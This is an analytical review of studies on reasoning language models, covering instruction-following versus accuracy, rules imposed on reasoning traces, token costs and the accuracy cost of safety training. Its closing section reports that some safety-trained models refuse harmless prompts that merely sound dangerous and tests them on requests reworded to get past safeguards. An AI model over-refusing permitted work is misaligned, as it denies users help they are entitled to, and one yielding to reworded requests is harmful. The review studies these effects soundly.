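Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice correctness to follow instructions, or the reverse. In four of the weaker models, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only one of the two. But low success rates would produce that pattern even if correctness and compliance were independent. The Llama 8B model got 36% of the problems right and followed every instruction on 22%. If the two were independent, 8% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant.

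Their experiment with reminders is better evidence. They extended each trace with the word "Wait" and then repeated the instructions just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. These results look like competition between following the instructions and solving the problem, but interrupting a finished trace may also lower accuracy by itself. A control that repeated the mathematics problem instead of the instructions would separate the two effects.

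Fu and colleagues found that compliance was lower when reasoning traces were longer in the three models they examined. The longer traces may again just reflect harder problems. But when they forced a small model to keep thinking by adding "Wait" between two and eight times, its compliance on grade-school problems fell steadily. They suggest that an instruction has less influence on the answer when thousands of tokens separate the two.

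### Code style, general knowledge and counting

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added one to six style rules, such as a limit on line length or a required licence notice, to 500 short Python problems. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of rules rose from one to six, but the share that both passed and followed every rule fell sharply. Because the comparison starts at one rule, it would miss any drop in the pass rate caused by the first rule.

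The style rules interfered with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines short enough 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. The licence notice may have caused these drops, since its paragraphs make long lines unless the model breaks them up.

Formatting instructions reduce accuracy more on general-knowledge questions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 6–10% in every model it tested. DeepSeek's score fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

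The study's most dramatic figure is less useful because it compares different tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93% on single arithmetic problems without a formatting instruction and 27% on chains of three problems with one. If all three answers had to be right, the score would fall to about 80% even without the instruction (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). The remaining drop to 27% could come from the instruction, the chaining or both. A fair comparison would use the same chains with and without the instruction.

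#### A second task that competes with counting

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used a task whose load is easier to control. They showed a model a row of identical items and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the row length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity they measured was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

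They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash a second task alongside the counting. To check that the extra text alone wasn't the problem, they also tried two easier additions of about the same length: a grid puzzle with the answer printed in the prompt, and a reading question. With these controls, counting capacity stayed between 90% and 103% of its usual value.

In each model, one demanding task lowered capacity further. Claude's fell to 67% when it also had to follow a chain of pointers, where each item identifies the next, a drop that occurred in all five repeats. Gemini's fell to 81% when it had to apply a rule to a grid, but the length-matched control had already lowered it to 91%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

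In single runs, another task, applying a rule to a single row, seemed to lower capacity by 36% in one model and 28% in the other. But over five runs, it lowered capacity no more than the controls did. Dai and Fan describe their evidence for a shared capacity as limited, and can't tell whether the two tasks draw on one resource or interfere in some other way.

The result for Claude is still a fairly clean example of one task making another harder. But following pointers is much more demanding than most presentation requirements. A similar experiment with word limits or tone instructions is needed to show whether these also reduce counting capacity.

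### What it takes to follow several instructions at once

A model also needs tokens to meet a requirement. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance in conversations where the user states one to three format constraints at different points. Only the model's last response is scored, and it must satisfy all of them. A program checks each constraint, which can be as specific as placing a keyword at an exact word position.

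Across 14 models, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each added constraint therefore multiplied the pass rate by about 0.61:

20.5 / 33.4 ≈ 0.61 and 12.5 / 20.5 ≈ 0.61

If the pattern continued, about 5% of responses would pass with five constraints, but the benchmark's tasks have at most three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of all tasks.

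Models satisfied only 33% to 40% of individual constraints, so the factor of 0.61 isn't the chance of satisfying one more. If successes were independent, about 14% of responses would satisfy both constraints when given two, and 5% would satisfy all three when given three. The actual rates are higher, probably because successes cluster in the stronger models and the easier tasks.

The satisfaction rate for individual constraints barely changed as their number grew, so Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to satisfy. But their benchmark may hide some of the difficulty, because they kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which removes the most difficult combinations.

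Constraints on meaning, such as tone, persona or scope, were much easier to meet. Models met 90.6% of them, as judged by language models. Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns. But on the SEQUOR benchmark, which *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews, accuracy fell over 50 turns by more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several.

#### The price in tokens

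Thinking helped a lot. Xu and colleagues turned it on and off for two Qwen3.5 models and varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Setting | Tasks passed | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking off | 16.0% | About 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking on | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking off | 22.3% | About 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking on | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
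| gpt-oss-120b | Low effort | 12.7% | 767 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium effort | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High effort | 23.1% | 4,088 |

The range of 5,300 to 6,100 extra tokens covers both Qwen3.5 models. Dividing the extra tokens by the gain in the pass rate gives the number of tokens needed for each additional fully compliant response. For Qwen3.5 27B, this is between 30,000 and 35,000 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, it rises from about 12,000 tokens when going from low effort to medium to about 43,000 when going from medium to high.

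These figures don't show how much of the thinking went into the constraints, because every task in the benchmark has at least one. The model may have spent most of the extra 5,000 tokens on the content of its reply. Separating the two would require running the same conversations with thinking on and no constraints. The benchmark's format checks also don't measure the quality of the content, so a useless reply could pass if it followed every rule.

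### When reasoning makes compliance worse

A year and a half earlier, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *When Thinking Fails*. They found that models usually followed instructions less well when asked to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple checkable instructions, compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B's compliance fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%. On ComplexBench, which has longer and more interdependent instructions, every model did worse.

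A reading of the responses showed that models that reasoned first tended to concentrate on the content and neglect simple rules such as word limits. They also added helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to contain no English. Reasoning helped in other cases, especially when the instruction called for valid JSON, a particular layout or a rare letter used a set number of times.

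The two studies tested different kinds of models. Most of the models in *When Thinking Fails* had no training in long reasoning and reasoned only because a prompt told them to, and the smallest had 1 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-120b, in the other study, are newer, and their developers trained them to reason. Even in 2025, though, reasoning did little harm to compliance in the strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest, fell from 90.6% to 90.2% with the prompt, and its built-in thinking mode also scored 90.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long trace.

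The tasks also differed. Strong models already followed most IFEval instructions without thinking, so reasoning could improve little and could do harm in several ways. Placing a keyword at an exact word position is much harder without planning the sentence. Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions at once and found that DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of the IFEval result. In its traces, R1 went through the instructions one by one. This suggests that checking helps more as the number of instructions grows.

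Finally, the sampling settings can reverse the result. Li, Yu and colleagues always had the models choose their most probable next token. When Xu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5 9B and thinking turned on, the model fell into repetition and used up all 32,000 tokens on 72.9% of the tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, only 2.1% of responses ran out of tokens. Under the original setting, thinking would have appeared to ruin compliance. This repetition problem can't explain the losses of ordinary models like Llama 3 8B, but it may have affected the small reasoning models in *When Thinking Fails*.

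The two 2025 studies also differ on whether compliance is correlated with the length of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues found a correlation, but Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful one. Fu's best evidence for an effect of length is the experiment with forced extra thinking, which tested only a single model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The evidence favours letting current reasoning models think when the instructions are many or demanding. When there are only one or two simple rules, thinking may make the response more expensive without improving it.

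### Tens and hundreds of rules

Developers' standing instructions can contain dozens of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule.

| Number of rules | Perfect responses, Claude Sonnet 5 | Perfect responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Perfect responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
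|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model follows each of *N* rules independently with probability *p*, the share of perfect responses is *p* to the power *N*, which falls as the list grows even if *p* stays the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the results at 10, 20 and 40 rules correspond to success rates per rule of 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5%. At 80 rules, a rate of 96.5% would still give about 9 perfect responses out of 160, but the model produced none.

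So the model must have been getting worse at the individual rules as well, even though the added rules were mostly easy ones about single words. The word-count range stayed the same, so the required words took up a growing share of the essay, and the lack of room may partly explain the decline.

Giving credit only when a response follows every instruction also makes the decline look more abrupt than it is. In IFScale, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model still included 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed almost every instruction up to a certain number and then deteriorated quickly, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.

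Eliav found one case in which checking the rules seems to have replaced the task. When given 40 or more rules as prose or a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash often returned no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. At 40 rules, its compliance was 18.1 points lower with prose than with a plain list. None of the other four models had this problem, so it may be a fault in how Gemini 3.5 Flash separates its trace from its answer.

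#### Counting the rules a model can hold

Kutomanov tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once, using the simplest possible rules. GPT-4o mini had to copy out a meaningless text and replace certain words with others. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), puts the limits of seven models between 10 and 36 rules, this time at a success rate of 50%. GPT-4o mini, one of the seven, should handle more rules when only half of the replacements have to be right, yet its new limit is at most 36. The limit therefore depends heavily on the statistical method, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a fixed property of the model.

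The follow-up is more useful for its analysis of errors. A model can lose its place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covers. The original study didn't count the last kind of error. Dipankar Sarkar reanalyzed the GPT-4o mini responses whose line structure was intact and found that these unwanted changes outnumbered the failed replacements. In 95% of these changes, the model inserted a word that belonged to one of the rules.

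Unwanted changes occurred even with only one rule. In 66% of the responses with unwanted changes, the model made every required replacement correctly. Those responses would have received full marks on a test of rule-following, even though the model had damaged the text it was supposed to copy.

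## Experiments that dictate how the reasoning is written

When a requirement applies only to the answer, a reasoning model can solve the problem in its trace first and deal with the format afterwards. When the trace itself has to be, for example, in French, in JSON or under 80 words, the model must meet that requirement while it is still working on the problem, so the requirement might do more harm.

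### A reward for keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the first model, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for right answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

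For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

Language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 4,000 words with 3,600 in the target language therefore earns a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a right answer with a mixed-language trace never scores below a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the target language. The training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the language reward has the most influence when all the attempts are right or all are wrong.

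DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward to measure its effects. The traces' consistency stayed stable with the reward and steadily declined without it. The reward left accuracy about the same in mathematics but slightly lowered it in programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces. By contrast, it applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

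A result from one small model is weak evidence, but a second experiment supports it. *Think Natively* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. When trained without the language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but responded to every question in English.

### Making a model think in the user's language

The loss can be much larger when the model has had little practice reasoning in the language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages, including Thai, Swahili and Telugu. They first used the prompt to ask the model to think in a particular language. Then, to force it to do so, they started its reasoning trace with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into that language.

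The table shows the results on AIME. "Match" is the share of traces in the requested language.

| Model | Match, requested | Match, forced | Accuracy, requested | Accuracy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
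| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% | 84.1% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

Asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. When asked for French, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model almost always reasoned in English, and when asked for Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. Forcing the language largely fixed this but reduced every model's correct answers on AIME by at least a third, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's by just over half.

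Qi and colleagues write that the drop shrinks as models get larger. That is roughly true on AIME if the drop is measured as a share of the original score. In percentage points, though, the larger Skywork model lost more than the smaller one on both AIME and the graduate-level science questions.

The loss probably comes more from the language itself than from obeying an instruction. The models were consistently more accurate when they reasoned in English, even about questions in other languages. On grade-school problems, the larger DeepSeek model already used the requested language 94.0% of the time, and forcing it to do so raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Length may also contribute, since many models need more tokens to write a sentence in Thai or Telugu than in English, and a longer trace is more likely to reach a cap.

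#### A little extra training

Qi and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The match rate rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on every test. With 250 solutions, accuracy recovered only slightly, and the match rate sometimes fell.

This result shows that a small training set can change the language a model thinks in without making it good at reasoning in that language. It doesn't show how much accuracy a large training set would recover. Some of the drop in accuracy may also have come from training on machine-translated solutions, or from training on so few examples. Training a second copy of the model on the same solutions in English would have shown how much of the drop came from the language.

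### Whether models obey instructions about the trace

A required language is one of the easier rules for models to follow in their reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models 300 questions, each with one rule for the reasoning. Each rule specified a language, set a word limit, banned commas, or required JSON, capital letters or a closing disclaimer. In a second condition, the models had to write out their reasoning in the visible response and apply the same rule there.

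On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of visible responses but only 15.6% of traces. No model wrote its trace in JSON or capitals. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed the rule in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of responses.

Even 15.6% is generous. Of the 52 language rules, 14 asked for English, which most models would have used anyway. The word limit was one that a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's ordinary traces already met. A model that ignored every rule could therefore score about 8%:

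(14 + 0.2 × 53) / 300 ≈ 8%

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cause is training that rewards right answers and gives little weight to the trace, which fits DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1-Zero. The visible response also has an advantage in the comparison, because the model has already solved the problem by then and only has to write up the solution.

DeepSeek-R1 is an odd exception. It followed every language rule in this test, including 11 that required French, but Qi and colleagues report that it reasoned in English when they asked for French. Kwon's stricter wording, which explicitly ruled out other languages, may explain the difference.

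Models also complied less often on harder questions. Across the five question sources, compliance in the trace and accuracy had an average correlation of 0.78. Each model's correlation rests on only five points, but it was positive for all six models and remained positive after an adjustment for trace length.

#### What happens to accuracy when they do obey

Kwon and colleagues tried two ways of raising compliance. The first was to tell a model that its reasoning trace had broken the rule and have it answer again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points, and accuracy also rose. But the model had a second attempt at the question with its earlier reasoning in view, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that following the rule is harmless. The second traces were also often shorter, which made the word limit easier to meet.

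The second way was to train gpt-oss-20b on examples of rule-following traces.

| Training | Compliance in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| 953 examples | 44% | 68% |

The first drop in accuracy is about 12 questions out of 300, which could be chance. The second, of about 27 questions, is less likely to be. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because the training examples came from a different kind of question. The examples for the word limit could also have contributed. To make them, Kwon and colleagues shortened a trace with a language model and then cut it off at the limit, and training on traces that stop partway could teach a model to stop too early. As with the language experiment, a copy trained on the unaltered traces would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the training.

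### Terse reasoning with a readable answer

The opposite approach is to let the model reason in whatever shorthand suits the problem and make only the answer readable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning*, do this with prompts alone, in three steps:

1. The model classifies the question as mathematics, logic, programming or general knowledge.
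2. It reasons in a compact notation for that subject, such as equations for mathematics or pseudocode for programming.
3. It turns the compact reasoning into an explanation in ordinary language.

With Qwen3-14B, this used 58.7% fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and scored higher on all eight tests, by an average of 5.3 points. The time per grade-school problem fell less, from 58.3 seconds to 42.1.

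Most of the saving is possible without the method. Asking the model to be concise saved 54.2% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. Restricting it to numbers and symbols saved 66.2% but lowered its score on the harder mathematics test from 41.2% to 36.8%, so some of the omitted words had helped it solve problems.

Those mathematics scores are surprisingly low. Guan and colleagues tested six models of broadly similar size on 500 problems from the same collection, and the models averaged 94.6% with full thinking. The baseline was therefore probably a fairly short visible solution rather than a long reasoning trace, so the savings may not carry over to reasoning models with thinking on.

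The study also estimates that 68% of the tokens in 500 traces from OpenAI's o1 explain the reasoning instead of advancing it. OpenAI hides o1's raw traces, so these must have been visible answers or summaries, which are meant to explain. The measure is also doubtful. The study treats a high score as a sign of dense information, but the formula, 1 minus the ratio of compressed to original length, gives the highest scores to repetitive text.

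The most relevant result for a developer is how many tokens the readable answer adds. Without the third step, which writes that answer, the method saved 61% of the tokens instead of 57%. If ordinary reasoning took 1,000 tokens, the terse version would take 390 and the version with a readable answer 430. That 40-token difference seems too small, since the answer in the study's worked example repeats the whole derivation of an integral and is no shorter than the terse reasoning. Even so, a readable answer should usually take fewer tokens than a readable trace, because it can leave out failed attempts.

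### Phrases that recur in every trace

*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land et al., 2026) presents a way to save tokens without making the reasoning trace harder to read. Reasoning traces are full of stock phrases such as "Wait, hold on" and "let us verify". Once a model has begun one of these phrases, the rest is easy to predict, but the model still generates it one token at a time.

The researchers collected each model's most frequent phrases, added 250 of them to its vocabulary as single "supertokens", and trained the model to use them. In QwQ-32B's traces, such phrases covered 15.2% of all tokens. Each phrase still takes one token, so the saving must be smaller than 15.2%. It would be 7.6% if every phrase were originally two tokens long.

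Across three models and five mathematics tests, traces became 8.1% shorter on average. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and test. The results were inconclusive in 11 and showed a real loss in one, where a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 78.1% to 74.8% on MATH-500. A copy trained on the same data without supertokens scored 75.2%, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training.

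An 8% saving is small next to the 58.7% from terse reasoning, but it leaves every step in place. Cutting words looks much safer when the reasoning is short. *Shorthand for Thought* cites other tests in which TokenSkip, which drops less important tokens, lost more than 20 points on long traces. In the dual-density study, which seems to have used short traces, TokenSkip saved 53.5% of the tokens without losing any points.

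The stock phrases may also affect the reasoning. Correct traces contained more phrases for checking and recovering from mistakes, and incorrect ones more repeated hedging. Harder problems probably produce more hedging anyway, so this doesn't show that the phrases affect the result. But banning "wait" to make traces tidier could remove the start of a correction.

### Prescribed styles in small and large models

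A developer can also tell a model which method of reasoning to use. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five styles of reasoning on 15 open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The table shows results for one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-7B-Instruct. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Prescribed style | Grade-school mathematics | Logic questions | Game of 24 | Average of all five tests |
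|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 92.4% | 40.0% | 17.6% | 50.2% |
| Short drafts | 92.8% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Symbolic sketches | 89.8% | 51.8% | 24.4% | 52.5% |
| Several branches, then a vote | 91.6% | 32.8% | 16.4% | 47.8% |
| Trying paths and backtracking | 92.0% | 29.4% | 15.4% | 48.0% |

The two concise styles did best on average. The two styles that search through alternatives helped only the large models (more than 15 billion parameters), and mainly on AIME and the Game of 24. Short drafts did fairly well at every model size. Small models often ignored the instructions about style and how to present the answer.

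Guo and colleagues conclude that small models fail because their reasoning is unreliable, not because they run out of tokens. This is hard to accept for the search styles, because the study limited responses to 512 tokens on the logic questions and 2,048 on AIME, and exploring several branches takes more tokens than writing a short draft. In their detailed example from the Game of 24, 15 of 25 responses gave no final answer, many because the model was stuck in a loop.

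The scoring has problems too. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, small and medium models averaged little more than 6% at best, although guessing among five options would give 20%. The sample prompts called for a boxed "final numerical answer" when the options were letters, so many of these failures were probably formatting errors. In the detailed example, five responses got credit for saying that the puzzle had no solution, even though three others solved it.

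The study also trained Qwen-7B-Instruct to choose a style for each question. Training on labelled examples gave an average of 53.3%, slightly worse than always using short drafts. Reinforcement learning reached 58.8%, partly by letting the model invent its own styles. A fixed style therefore seems a poor choice when questions vary, at least for a model of this size.

### What a readable trace is worth

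Kwon and colleagues argue that a trace that follows the user's rules is easier to check. For example, a program could verify each step of a trace in JSON, and someone who doesn't read English could follow the reasoning in their own language. None of these studies measured these advantages. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people would benefit from traces in their own language, and that a user study is needed to test this. They also note that a model may not use its written trace to reach the answer.

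The drawbacks are better documented. Keeping the trace in a language the model reasons in well seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, which is probably acceptable to anyone who has to debug the model. Forcing an unfamiliar language is much harder to justify. With the larger Skywork model, a user would get about 15 more wrong answers per 100 AIME problems, and would have to find those mistakes in the trace just to recover the lost accuracy.

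Many users would never see the benefit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show them at most a summary of the trace. The summary can be in the user's language even if the model reasoned in another.

For reviewers who need the full trace, translating it afterwards is usually better, since a translation can contain errors but can't change an answer the model has already given. Translating a trace would roughly double its output tokens. If reviewers read one trace in 20, that adds about 5% to the total, and a cheaper model could do the translating.

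## What safety training and safety reasoning cost

Making a reasoning model safer can reduce its accuracy, increase the number of tokens it uses, or both. Safety training may make the model worse at harmless tasks such as mathematics. Safety reasoning uses tokens on every query where the model considers whether to answer. Researchers measure the side effects of safety training by asking a model the same harmless questions before and after training. To find out what safety reasoning contributes, they shorten, lengthen or remove the reasoning trace and check whether the model still refuses the same requests.

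### Training for reasoning, then for safety

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to three 32-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained to reason, all starting from the same ordinary Qwen model. Each model went through 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses five times. The researchers tested the models before and after this training on science and mathematics questions and on 1,000 harmful questions.

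The models needed this training because learning to reason had made them less safe. The ordinary Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, one of the reasoning models, did so for 60.4%.

Huang and colleagues compared two sets of training examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every trace is the same six words, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal follows. The traces in SafeChain, an existing dataset, are long and vary with the request. In one example, a user asks for secret FBI files, and the trace uses nearly 300 words to discuss the user's possible motives, the law, the harm a leak could do and how to word the refusal.

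The table shows accuracy on the GPQA science questions and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after SafeChain | GPQA after DirectRefusal | Harmful before | Harmful after SafeChain | Harmful after DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59% | 51.52% | 35.35% | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56% | 54.55% | 40.40% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
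| LIMO-32B | 49.49% | 41.41% | 34.85% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 15.16 points, LIMO's by 14.64 and s1.1's by more than 23. The DeepSeek model fell to 40.40%, the same score as the ordinary Qwen model before reasoning training, and the other two fell below that. On the MATH-500 competition problems, s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, below the ordinary Qwen model's 65.2%.

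SafeChain reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal but gave much weaker protection. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often. The comparison favours DirectRefusal on safety, though, because its training requests come from the same collection as the test questions.

#### Whether the traces became shorter

A model trained on thousands of six-word traces might skip its working on mathematics too. That would explain why the DirectRefusal models did no better than a model without reasoning training. But Huang and colleagues don't report how long the traces on mathematics were before or after the safety training.

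The only example that allows a comparison is a request for a Spanish swear word, not a mathematics problem. Before safety training, s1.1-32B wrote around 900 words of reasoning in response. It wrote about half as many after SafeChain training and only six after DirectRefusal. Counting the tokens in the mathematics traces would have taken little extra work and would have shown whether safety training made the model's reasoning worse or mostly stopped it from reasoning.

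### How much depends on the recipe

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that training on their dataset left reasoning almost intact. Their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 83.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.3% to 39.6% on LiveCodeBench programming problems. It solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems after training, which could easily be chance.

Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this one, but they didn't repeat the same training. The full SafeChain dataset has 40,000 examples, and 55% of them are harmless requests that the model should answer. Huang and colleagues picked 1,000 of the harmful ones. Their training data therefore had no cases where the right response was to help.

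Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same 40,000 requests with responses from GPT-3.5, which writes no reasoning trace. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Because the requests were identical, the loss must come from the responses, and the most obvious difference is the missing trace. The model also became much safer, responding safely to 95.2% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 53.4% after training on the SafeChain traces.

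*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison of recipes. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, varying only the kind of response. The table gives averages over the four models. Accuracy covers mathematics and programming, and the harmful requests include versions reworded to get past a model's safeguards.

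| Traces in the safety training | Accuracy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.8% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 as usual | 64.0% | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1, told to watch for risks | 65.1% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse without wavering | 62.7% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short, written by GPT-4o | 63.7% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
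| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | 64.1% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Empty, followed by a fixed refusal | 56.0% | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Every training recipe that included some reasoning lowered the average score by about 2 points or less. Training on empty traces lowered it by almost 9 points, but the losses varied by model and subject. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but kept its programming score, while Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on programming but kept its mathematics score. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score did not fall, but it gained no protection. These models may have learned to skip the trace for only some kinds of question.

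Another likely cause of the large losses in *Safety Tax* is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that a rate of 0.000005 worked best on their 7-billion-parameter model, and that higher rates markedly reduced its reasoning accuracy and made it less safe. *Safety Tax* used a rate of ten times 0.000005.

The results for STAR-1 fit this explanation. The dataset contains 1,000 harmful requests with traces that apply a written safety policy. Wang, Tu and colleagues (*STAR-1*, 2025) trained five DeepSeek models on it at a learning rate of 0.00001, and average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. Another group later trained s1.1-7B on the same examples at a learning rate of 0.00005, and accuracy fell by 17.1 points. The models and tests also differed, so the learning rate may not account for the whole gap.

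### Safety examples in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame the safety tax on a mismatch of style. Another model usually writes the safety traces, so training on them pulls the target model away from its normal way of reasoning.

Their remedy, called DGR, has the target model rewrite each trace and answer in its own words. If the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions, DGR keeps the original text. The target model then trains on the result.

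Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

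Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Even the best of these models was 9 points less accurate than before safety training. On a slightly different set of tests, the accuracy of s1.1-32B fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal text and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten version.

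The gains are real, but they may not come from matching the model's style. When a reasoning model puts a six-word trace in its own words, it probably also makes the trace longer and more varied. A useful control would have a different model rewrite the traces to the same length.

Xie and colleagues also compared the wording of mathematics responses before and after safety training and found that accuracy fell as the wording drifted from the original. This is weaker evidence, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different responses anyway.

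Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals to do mathematics rather than from worse reasoning. Given harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 often fell back on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Xie and colleagues use this habit to explain why the mathematics responses had so little wording in common with the originals. That explanation makes sense only if the models also wrote the stock phrases in reply to mathematics problems.

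Truncation may also have affected the scores, because the trace and answer had to fit within 5,000 tokens. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. The cap probably cut off many of s1.1-7B's responses. With such a tight cap, safety training could change accuracy just by making responses longer or shorter.

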